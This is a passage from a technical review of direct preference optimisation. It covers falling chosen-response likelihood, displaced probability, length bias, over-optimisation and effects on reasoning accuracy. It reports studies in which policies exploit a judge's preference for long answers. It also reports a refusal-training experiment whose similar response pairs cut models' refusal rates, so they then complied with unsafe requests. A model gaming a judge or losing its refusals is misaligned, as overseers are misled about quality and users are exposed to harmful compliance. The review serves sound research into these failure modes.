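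Their conclusion holds for the best answers the model can give, but not for its average answer. Suppose good answers make up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones, and the reference model writes good and bad answers equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency to the tenth power, and the optimal policy writes a good answer 99.97% of the time. A model can therefore become much better than its average chosen response without writing anything new. The good answers still have to be in the data, because the ratio is zero divided by zero for a response that appears in neither distribution.

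A bigger problem with using these theorems against the benign reading is that chosen responses don't lose probability in the lookup table when the dataset has one pair per prompt, as is typical. Each chosen response has then won every comparison it was in, so its recorded win rate is 100%. Any model implies a lower rate, so each step must make the response more likely. When chosen responses do lose probability in such a dataset, shared parameters are responsible, and we can't use a theorem that omits them to work out where that probability goes.

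A small experiment in the *Sampling Quality* paper shows that training on one response can also affect similar ones. One step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also raised the probability of a response that was similar in meaning to the chosen one but not in the data, while the probability of an unrelated response hardly changed. When the step used a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely, which the paper attributes partly to such correlations between responses.

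So generalisation can lead to better answers even where the coverage theorems don't guarantee them. A good unseen answer may gain probability because it resembles chosen responses to this prompt or to others, but so may a bad one if the features it shares with them aren't the ones that make an answer good.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked for this kind of transfer over whole training runs. They split the DPO gradient into a part that raises the likelihood of chosen responses and a part that lowers the likelihood of rejected ones. They then took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and checked which part was moving the model towards those answers at earlier points in training.

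For Pythia 2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the push towards chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its eventual answers on prompts like those in the training data, and the push against rejected responses had no clear effect. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the push against rejected responses first moved the model away from its eventual answers, then towards them later in training. Qwen3-1.7B also showed this late effect. Pushing down rejected responses can therefore shape answers to prompts that the training data didn't cover. But the method measures movement towards the final answers whether they are good or bad, and Wang and colleagues say that the contrast does not by itself indicate better or worse performance.

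They also describe an earlier analysis by Ren and Sutherland of a single training step that only lowers the probability of one response. The lost probability goes mainly to other responses that the model already favours. If the same happened in DPO, most of it would go to good answers only if the model already favoured good answers, and an excellent answer that the model rarely gives would gain little. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming this, because DPO pushes chosen responses up at the same time, and the balance between the upward and downward pushes changes during training.

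### A lower loss with a lower win rate

The loss wouldn't reveal a drift towards worse answers. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, partly because the dataset may not cover every response a model can give. In one example, the starting model writes only two responses, and the dataset consists of its samples. A policy that ranks those two correctly has a lower loss than the starting model, but it gives worse answers if most of its probability is on a third, much worse response.

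More surprisingly, the mismatch also occurs when the comparisons cover every response. Zhang and Ranganath simulate a prompt with three possible responses. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer A to C about 93% of the time. The starting model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. Each comparison is between a response from the new policy and one from the starting model, and the loss uses the exact preference probabilities, so there is no sampling noise. Zhang and Ranganath drew policies at random until they had 5,000 with a lower loss than the starting model, then plotted loss against win rate. Some policies had both a lower loss and a lower win rate than others.

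They also give two specific pairs of policies. The losses and win rates below follow from the stated probabilities with $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Pair 1, lower loss | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 51% |
| Pair 1, higher win rate | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% |
| Pair 2, lower loss | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.588 | 69% |
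| Pair 2, higher win rate | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.638 | 71% |

Zhang and Ranganath report different values for pair 1 (losses of 0.51 and 0.78, win rates of 54% and 67%), but the order is the same. Their figures for pair 2 agree to within 0.01.

In pair 1, the policy that nearly always writes A wins far more comparisons but has the higher loss, because it has cut the probability of B from 50% to 0.1%. The loss depends on log-ratios, so this cut makes the policy's implicit reward for B lower than for C, although judges slightly prefer B. This hardly matters in practice, because the policy almost never writes B.

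Pair 1 is a striking example, but its second policy has a higher loss than the starting model, so minimising the DPO loss would not favour moving to it. Pair 2 is the fairer test because both policies have a lower loss than the starting model. In that pair, the policy with the lower loss also has the lower win rate, by less than two points. It has moved slightly further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.87 against 0.86, so the regularisation that DPO is supposed to provide doesn't account for the difference.

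These policies were built from random draws and hand-picked numbers rather than by gradient descent on a language model, and the mismatch doesn't depend on a fall in chosen likelihood. The result means that a developer can't treat a falling loss as evidence that displaced probability moved to good responses. It doesn't provide an estimate of how often the loss falls in practice without that happening.

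Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia 2.8B don't settle that either. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, DPO reached roughly the win rate that its theoretical optimum predicts when $\beta$ was large, and fell short of it when $\beta$ was small. But RLHF, which doesn't use DPO's loss, also fell well short of its predicted win rate. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that difficulties in optimisation are the cause.

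### Training on "No" and getting "Yes"

Razin and colleagues supply actual cases of harm. In the run described earlier, where Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". The outcome was worse when the two responses in the pair meant nearly the same thing. Every prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, each run of DPO used a single prompt:

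| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The probabilities are for the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Variants of the chosen token also gained probability, so not all of the displaced probability went to a wrong answer.

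They explain this by how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and has another vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between the scores of the chosen token $y_w$ and the rejected token $y_l$, training moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, and any other token whose vector points in that direction also scores higher. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors have in common, including the meaning that made the chosen token right.

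An example with invented numbers shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Each word has a vector whose first coordinate represents assent, with negative values for denial, and whose second represents being a plain reply. The vectors are (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 0) for the more emphatic "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), the same vector as "Yes". Adding that vector to the hidden state raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. If "Yes", "No" and "Never" began with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end with about 0.46, 0.53 and 0.004. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 2 nats, as DPO is meant to do, but the model now answers "Yes" almost half the time.

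This also explains an apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues, who prove that the likelihood of the chosen response rises when both responses are single tokens. Their proof assumes that the hidden state is fixed and training changes only the token vectors. The increase is no longer guaranteed when training can also change the hidden state, which affects every token's score.

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment than the one with one-token answers. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked between them. The models already refused fairly often before this training, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of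 pairs.

DPO lowered the loss and made the chosen responses less likely. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. After training, the models complied with some prompts that they had refused twice before. The training had no helpfulness goal that could have reduced refusals.

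The experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that the fall is a harmless side effect of moving away from the reference model. The model itself generated the response pairs, so the KL identity doesn't by itself require chosen responses to become less likely. The harm also appears in the answers the models generate, not just in the likelihood of responses in the dataset.

Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers to see which caused the drop in refusals. Refusal rates dropped after training on pairs of refusals, as their account predicts. They also dropped after training on pairs of compliant answers, which fits the account less well. The chosen response in those pairs already complied with the request, so the probability it lost was not taken from a refusal. The model may instead have learned to comply from the examples. The drop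 on the full dataset could be a mixture of both effects.

A comparison with other data makes the similarity of paired responses a more convincing explanation. Training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled responses, which come from many different models, made the chosen responses more likely, and the refusal rate did not collapse. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but keeping only dissimilar pairs from the original dataset also prevented the drop in refusals.

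Razin and colleagues don't claim that such harm is the rule. They accept that displacement "may often be benign" in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models. But they argue that this success doesn't rule out harm when the goal is narrower, such as refusal. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another, whereas the main alternative to refusing an unsafe request is complying with it.

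Their theory doesn't predict which kind of displacement a developer will get. For responses longer than one token, they say it is difficult to describe in general which responses gain probability or whether the result will be benign. They chose refusals partly because a judge can easily sort the answers into good and bad. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In both sets of harmful cases, the two responses in each pair do nearly the same thing ("No" and "Never", or two refusals of the same request). Developers will produce many such pairs if they sample both responses from one already competent model, and fewer if they pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's.

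## Win rates and answer length in open-ended chat

Razin and colleagues found harm in refusal training but accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following. The evidence from chat and summarisation suggests that answers often improve while the chosen likelihood falls a little, but get worse as it falls further. It is much harder to show that the likelihood itself contributes to either change, partly because DPO tends to make answers longer, which can raise the win rate and lower the chosen likelihood at the same time.

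### A peak at middling likelihood

Shi and colleagues trained their 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The hinge loss stops rewarding a wider gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses once the gap reaches a set size. Their version also has a term that encourages the chosen response to stay more likely than it is under the reference model. For each loss, they tried six values of the main setting, which is $\beta$ for DPO.

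The experiments used a version of UltraFeedback with 62,600 training pairs and a private collection of over 100,000 examples that included multilingual conversations, code and tasks such as keeping an answer to a given length. Each run made at most one pass through the data. The reported likelihoods are per-token averages on validation pairs, with no adjustment for the reference model.

Their win probability uses a closed reward model to compare the policy's answers with a competitor's, mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo's, on the 433 private prompts. If the policy's answer scores $r_v$ and the competitor's scores $r_c$, the win probability is $\sigma(r_v - r_c)$. This differs from a win rate, since a policy that beats its competitor by 0.2 points on every prompt has a win rate of 100% but a win probability of 55%.

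The best policies had an intermediate chosen likelihood. Shi and colleagues plotted win probability against chosen likelihood, with a point for every 500 training steps, and fitted a line and a quadratic curve. The quadratic's root-mean-square error was about 24% lower for the 7B model and 26% lower for the 35B model. The pattern was similar when they replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet or either of two Llama 3 chat models.

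A quadratic can also fit a curve that rises and then levels off, so a good quadratic fit doesn't prove that there is a peak. The individual training runs are better evidence. With DPO and IPO, win probability fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback, in settings that produced a very wide gap between chosen and rejected likelihoods. The policies that combined the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood also didn't produce the best results.

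The chosen likelihood is therefore unreliable as a simple score for comparing checkpoints. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest value would often miss the best one, as would one who assumed that any further fall was harmless.

### Other explanations for the peak

Shi and colleagues say that a slightly lower likelihood helps because it makes the output more diverse, which helps the model generalise. Their data fit that explanation, but a peak would also appear if the likelihood had no effect on quality.

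Suppose that the win probability depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and that it is 50% at the start, 62% at a distance of 2 and 50% again at a distance of 4. If the chosen likelihood also drops by 0.1 nats per token for each unit of distance, a plot of win probability against likelihood will peak at 0.2 nats per token below the starting value. This peak would only mean that it is possible to train for too long, since raising the likelihood while keeping everything else fixed would not change the win probability.

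The plots can't rule this out. Changing $\beta$ or the number of steps alters more than the likelihood, and the plots also pool three different losses. The hinge runs, for instance, include a term that keeps the chosen likelihood up, but they also stop widening the gap at a different point from DPO. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so the points provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Shi and colleagues found that adding an NLL term made little difference to quality in the settings where it barely changed the likelihood, which fits either explanation.

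The decline in win probability, as measured by the reward model, might be smaller or larger than human judges would find. Shi and colleagues took the model's first place on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers, as evidence that it is a reliable stand-in for human judges. But an over-trained policy can write strange text unlike anything in that test.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

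Researchers had seen a similar rise and fall in RLHF before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its judgements. They then optimised against the second model's scores and tracked the first model's scores. Because the second model was an imperfect copy of the first, optimising its score too hard could lower the first model's score, an effect they call over-optimisation.

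DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same kind of curve in the TL;DR runs described earlier. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs.

They described the win rate with a formula from the earlier RLHF work:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

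Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and $R$ peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $R$ is the gain over the starting model, it falls back to zero at $d = e \cdot d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the formula isn't the only curve that fits the data well.

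The curves looked much the same with the square root of the average fall in log-probability of held-out chosen summaries in place of $d$. After SFT on the chosen summaries, that fall also roughly measures distance, so the second plot provides little separate evidence about likelihood.

The position of the peak also varied too much for any particular fall in likelihood to serve as a warning level. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after only a quarter of the data and then declined. The 1B model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or none. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

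They also trained a small recurrent network to make three choices in a row, with three options each time, so that they could track the probability of all 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in neither stage of training, although the DPO results varied a lot between repeats. This shows that probability can move to sequences outside the training data, but not that the result is worse, because the experiment has no independent measure of how good the unseen sequences are. In the language models, the falling win rate indicates that the responses got worse, but nobody can list every response that gained probability.

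### Factual recall and variety

Whether a lower likelihood goes with better or worse performance also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues tested their policies on 3,610 questions from NaturalQuestions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, both of which ask for short factual answers. Policies with a higher chosen likelihood generally scored better on both tests, with no sign that a middling likelihood was best.

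Part of that advantage may come from the scoring. The tests use a word-level F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that the answer includes. For a question about where Dakar is, one policy with a high likelihood answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. Another with a middling likelihood gave a correct two-sentence answer and scored 8.7%. The longer answer has 22 words after articles are removed, and only one matches, so its score is $2/(22+1)$.

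Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether the 7B model's NaturalQuestions answers were correct, regardless of wording. All the scores rose, but the trend was similar, so the link between likelihood and factual recall doesn't seem to come only from the original scoring penalizing answers written as full sentences.

They interpret this as better memorisation at higher likelihood. But the chosen responses in UltraFeedback are not answers to these questions, so making them likelier wouldn't directly teach the model the relevant facts. Alternatively, policies that give the chosen responses a high likelihood may have moved less from the starting model and lost less of its knowledge. Under either explanation, a policy can lose factual accuracy while its win probability on general prompts improves.

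Shi and colleagues found that, among policies trained with the same loss, those with a lower chosen likelihood tended to give more varied answers, and early in training this came with a higher win probability. They measured variety by counting the distinct sequences of one to five words or tokens across a policy's answers to different prompts, with a correction for length.

Variety is a weak explanation for that improvement, though. A policy that puts odd words into its answers will also produce more distinct sequences. Shi and colleagues accept that too much variety is harmful and propose using signals in the token probabilities to detect it. Their measurements show that variety and win probability rise together for a while, but whatever made the answers better could also have made them more varied.

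### How longer answers lower the chosen likelihood

A language model ends an answer by producing a stop token, so the probability of a complete response includes the probability of stopping at the end. If the reference model stops at the end of a chosen response with probability 0.9 and the policy stops there with probability 0.3, the response's log-likelihood falls by $\log(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.1$ nats, even if every other token is as likely as before.

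That one change can make answers much longer. If the same probabilities apply at the end of every further paragraph, the reference model writes an average of 0.1 extra paragraphs and the policy writes 2.3. The chosen response's log-likelihood falls by 1.1 nats whether the extra text is useful detail or padding.

The change may not affect the DPO loss. If the policy also becomes three times less likely to stop at the end of the rejected response, both responses lose 1.1 nats of log-likelihood and the margin stays the same. Training might cause this when chosen responses are slightly longer than rejected ones. Lowering the probability of a rejected response includes lowering the probability of stopping where it ends, and because the network's parameters are shared, this could also make the policy less likely to stop at the end of the chosen response.

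Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO greatly amplifies a small difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the TL;DR summaries and on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Chosen responses were on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in HH (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and about 8% longer in TL;DR (37.9 against 35.2), but the DPO models wrote answers roughly twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further from the reference model, produced longer answers.

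They also fit a linear regression of implicit reward on length. Length explained little of the variation in reward for the dataset's responses, but 30–46% for answers written by the policy. They conclude that the implicit reward has a strong length bias outside its training data.

Some of that relationship would arise without any bias towards length. On the policy's own answers, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total log-ratio tends to grow with answer length for any policy that differs from the reference model. This affects how to interpret the 30–46%, but not the finding that the answers doubled in length.

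Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant direct relationship between chosen likelihood and answer length. The correlation was −0.114 for the 7B model ($p = 0.266$) and 0.198 for the 35B model ($p = 0.173$). Their conclusion that there is no obvious correlation is fair, but these results don't rule one out.

The $p$-values imply about 97 checkpoints for the 7B model and 49 for the 35B model. Even if those checkpoints were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about −0.31 to 0.09 for the 7B model and from about −0.09 to 0.45 for the 35B model. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate tendency for answers to get longer as likelihood falls in the 7B model, and to get shorter in the 35B model.

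A correlation coefficient also measures only straight-line relationships. If answers average 300 tokens at a high likelihood, 400 at a middling one and 300 again at a low one, the correlation can be zero even though length depends on likelihood. Pooling the runs can also hide a relationship, because length could rise as likelihood falls within every run while differences between runs cancel this out. Some of the 433 prompts also specify a length, which limits how much the answers can grow.

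Per-token averages can also hide changes at the stop token. In a 200-token response, a drop of 1.1 nats in the stop token's log-probability lowers the average by only 0.0055 nats. A policy could start writing much longer responses with almost no change in the likelihood that Shi and colleagues plotted, so their result doesn't rule out the stop-token effect. Recording the probability of stopping separately would make the effect easier to see.

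### Searching for the most likely answer

The answers so far came from ordinary generation, which rarely produces the most probable answer. *From r to Q* tested the effect of searching for more probable answers with beam search. At each step, beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers, called beams, and extends them. With one beam, it takes the most probable next token each time.

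The token-level theory gives a reason to expect better answers from such a search. Rearranging the earlier equation for the implicit reward of a token, and adding it up over the first $K$ tokens, gives

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \big[r(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_{K+1}) - V^*(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the optimal policy gives the highest probability to partial answers with the best combination of reward so far, probability under the reference model and prospects for the rest of the answer. Searching for likely text under this policy therefore also selects for good text.

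*From r to Q* tested beam search on DPO models trained at three values of $\beta$, using GPT-4 to compare their outputs with the dataset's preferred TL;DR summaries on 256 held-out prompts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate dropped, even though GPT-4 tends to favour length. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation of the reward that the policy has learned.

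The test gives some support to both sides of the dispute. A modest search found better answers than the policy's usual ones, so the policy had given high probability to some good text. A wider search found long, poor answers that also scored highly, which shouldn't happen if the policy had learned the right reward.

It is unclear how much of this DPO caused. The comparison includes only DPO models, so it doesn't show whether the SFT model already gave high scores to long, poor summaries. The search method can also matter. Each extra token can only lower an answer's total log-probability, so many implementations divide the total by length, and that correction can itself favour long answers. Running the same search on the SFT model would separate these effects from those of preference training.

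### How a preference for length can hide harm

A fall in likelihood can look beneficial when the answers have only become longer. If a policy becomes less likely to end its answers, the likelihood it assigns to chosen responses falls and its own answers get longer. A judge that favours long answers then gives it a higher win rate, even if the content is no better.

Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 judged 13-billion-parameter models against OpenAI's Davinci-003. The win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the models' answers. Stronger models may write answers that are both longer and better, so bias may not explain all of the correlation. Still, treating such a judge's win rate as a pure measure of quality would be risky.

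This example, with invented numbers, shows how much a biased judge can miss. Suppose a fair judge compares answers from a policy and its starting model, and the log-odds that it prefers the policy's answer equal that answer's advantage in quality. A judge biased toward longer answers adds 0.6 to those log-odds for every 100 extra tokens in the policy's answer.

| Stage of training | Quality advantage | Extra tokens | Win rate, fair judge | Win rate, biased judge |
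|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Early | 0.3 | 100 | 57% | 71% |
| Middle | 0 | 200 | 50% | 77% |
| Late | −0.8 | 300 | 31% | 73% |

According to the fair judge, the policy is best early on and ends much worse than the starting model. The biased judge gives it the highest win rate at the middle stage, by which point the improvement is gone, and still prefers it by a wide margin at the end. If the chosen likelihood fell throughout this run, someone relying on the biased judge would conclude that a large fall is nearly harmless.

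A real judge might penalise answers that ramble, so a longer answer won't always hide a drop in quality. In the beam-search test, the summaries got bad enough to lose despite their length. The bias toward longer answers matters most when quality drops moderately and the extra text looks reasonable.

Length could also inflate the early gains in win rate cited by those who defend the fall in likelihood. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in implicit reward when the KL budget was small, and more in their 1B model than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. If so, some of the rise near the start of their win-rate curves may come from longer summaries rather than better ones.

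### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues changed the DPO objective to charge the policy $\alpha$ for each token it writes. The derivation otherwise goes through as before, and the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the chosen response is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the judge's preference, so the pair has less influence on training. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term equals 1. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27.

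For the same $\beta$, the length correction made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate, although the GPT-4 judge would be expected to favour longer answers. The correction made a clearer difference when answers were of similar length. Length-corrected runs with a small $\beta$ produced answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO runs with $\beta = 0.5$, but had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. They had also moved further from the reference model, so in this comparison a larger distance came with better answers once length was controlled for.

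The length correction also changed how training progressed. On HH with $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the SFT model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. The length-corrected run improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

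Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learned to exploit the judge's preference for length and failed to learn subtler features of good answers. These results also suggest that distance from the reference model is too crude to predict quality, since the better policy was further from the reference in one comparison and much closer in the other. Distance and chosen likelihood are closely related after SFT on the chosen responses, so the size of a fall in chosen likelihood may also be a poor guide to quality.

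Other work supports the idea that much of the extra length is unnecessary. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. Its method changes how the loss uses the likelihood of long responses, which shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

But correcting for length doesn't remove over-optimisation. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' correction to Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The corrected model did better than ordinary DPO for a given length, but worse at small KL divergences. Length may explain the early peak on HH, but the decline on TL;DR must have another cause as well.

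### Newer models

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar over-optimisation when they trained Gemma 2 2B on HH, so it isn't limited to Pythia or to summarisation. However, their plot uses KL divergence and doesn't show the effect of the chosen likelihood separately.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with other preference losses on models including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss. For general chat, they used ArenaHard and the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for differences in length between the two models' answers. This adjustment raised the win rate of one of their SFT models from 4.5% to 6.7%.

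Some of the losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared directly discourage a fall in chosen likelihood. Cal-DPO, for example, adds a penalty that pulls the chosen response's log-ratio towards a positive target and the rejected response's towards a negative one. The researchers found that, after tuning, every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse, and that the main difference was whether a loss compares the two responses or scores each separately.

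This fits the older finding that a higher chosen likelihood doesn't reliably produce better chat answers. The evidence is indirect because the losses differ in more than their effect on likelihood, and a penalty in the loss doesn't guarantee that the likelihood stayed high in a given run. It also may not carry over to tasks with fewer acceptable answers. For example, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) found that a positive implicit reward for the chosen response was a better indicator of good checkpoints than the margin or the accuracy.

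## Accuracy in reasoning and tool use

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so accuracy, unlike a win rate, doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In the best-known experiment of this kind, a loss that prevented the fall in chosen likelihood also gave much higher accuracy on school mathematics. But on harder problems in the same study, DPO didn't improve accuracy even though the chosen likelihood didn't fall. Several recent reasoning models have also improved under DPO.

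### Where the probability of a correct solution can go

When DPO training lowers the probability of a chosen response, the lost probability can shift to another good answer more easily in chat than in mathematics. Many small changes to a correct solution, such as a different digit, can make it wrong, whereas changing one word of a chat answer rarely matters.

Errors also build up over a long solution. In the earlier example of a 200-token response that loses 10 nats, each token keeps about 95% of its probability. Suppose that a tenth of the probability lost at each token goes to tokens that make the solution wrong, and the rest goes to harmless rewording. The chance of a new error is then about 0.5% per token, and only about 38% of solutions reach the end without one. If a hundredth of the lost probability goes to wrong tokens, about 91% do. (Both figures ignore the possibility that the model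 notices its mistake and corrects it.)

The counter-argument is that many different derivations reach the same answer. A solution can add the numbers in another order, name the variables differently or explain less, and still be correct. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that models can already produce such alternatives. Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 55.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, when it always wrote the most probable next token. It solved 70.7% when the researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. So on many problems that the model got wrong with the first method, the right answer was the most common one among its samples.

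Both arguments fit into one equation. Let $A$ be the probability that the policy solves a problem, which is the sum of its probabilities for all correct solutions, and let $A_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for the reference model. Dividing the probabilities of the correct solutions by $A$ or $A_{\text{ref}}$ gives two distributions over correct solutions only, $\pi^c$ and $\pi^c_{\text{ref}}$. If the chosen solutions are the reference model's own correct samples, then

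$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] = \log \frac{A}{A_{\text{ref}}} - \text{KL}\big(\pi^c_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^c\big)$$

The first term on the right is the change in accuracy. The second measures how much the policy has changed its mix of correct solutions, and it can only lower the chosen likelihood. A fall in that likelihood can therefore mean that the model solves fewer problems or that it has shifted probability among correct solutions.

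Suppose that the reference model solves a problem half the time, using ten correct solutions with a probability of 5% each:

| | Reference model | Policy that settles on one method | Policy that gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one correct solution | 5% | 81% | 1.55% |
| Probability of each of the other nine | 5% | 1% | 1.55% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% | 15.5% |
| Average change in chosen log-probability (nats) | 0 | −1.17 | −1.17 |

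The chosen likelihood falls by the same amount under both policies, although one solves the problem nearly every time and the other rarely does.

The equation also limits how much of a rise in log-probability can come from higher accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average log-probability of its correct solutions can rise by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the solutions in the training set gain more than that, the policy has learned to favour them over other correct solutions.

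### DPO with and without an NLL term

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own attempts at about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. They sorted these only by whether the final answer was correct, and drew chosen responses from the correct solutions and rejected responses from the incorrect ones. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so every problem had at least one correct solution. They formed ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering.

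Their loss adds an NLL term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1. The new term, unlike the DPO part, is divided by the number of tokens so that a long solution doesn't count for more than a short one.

On GSM8K, the whole-response log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training with plain DPO but rose with the NLL term. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew in both cases, so the gap alone would not have shown this difference. Test accuracy was 61.8% with plain DPO and 73.1% with the NLL term.

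Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison after fine-tuning the model on the chosen solutions. *From r to Q* predicts that the chosen log-probability will fall under this condition, and the fall was especially clear in this run. SFT had raised accuracy to 65.2%, but DPO lowered it to 60.3%, so a fall that theory predicts isn't necessarily harmless.

The chosen likelihood also fell in the run without SFT, but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. Training with the same loss on the same pairs improved one starting model and damaged the other.

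They ran similar experiments on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, which has harder competition problems:

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Plain DPO after SFT | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

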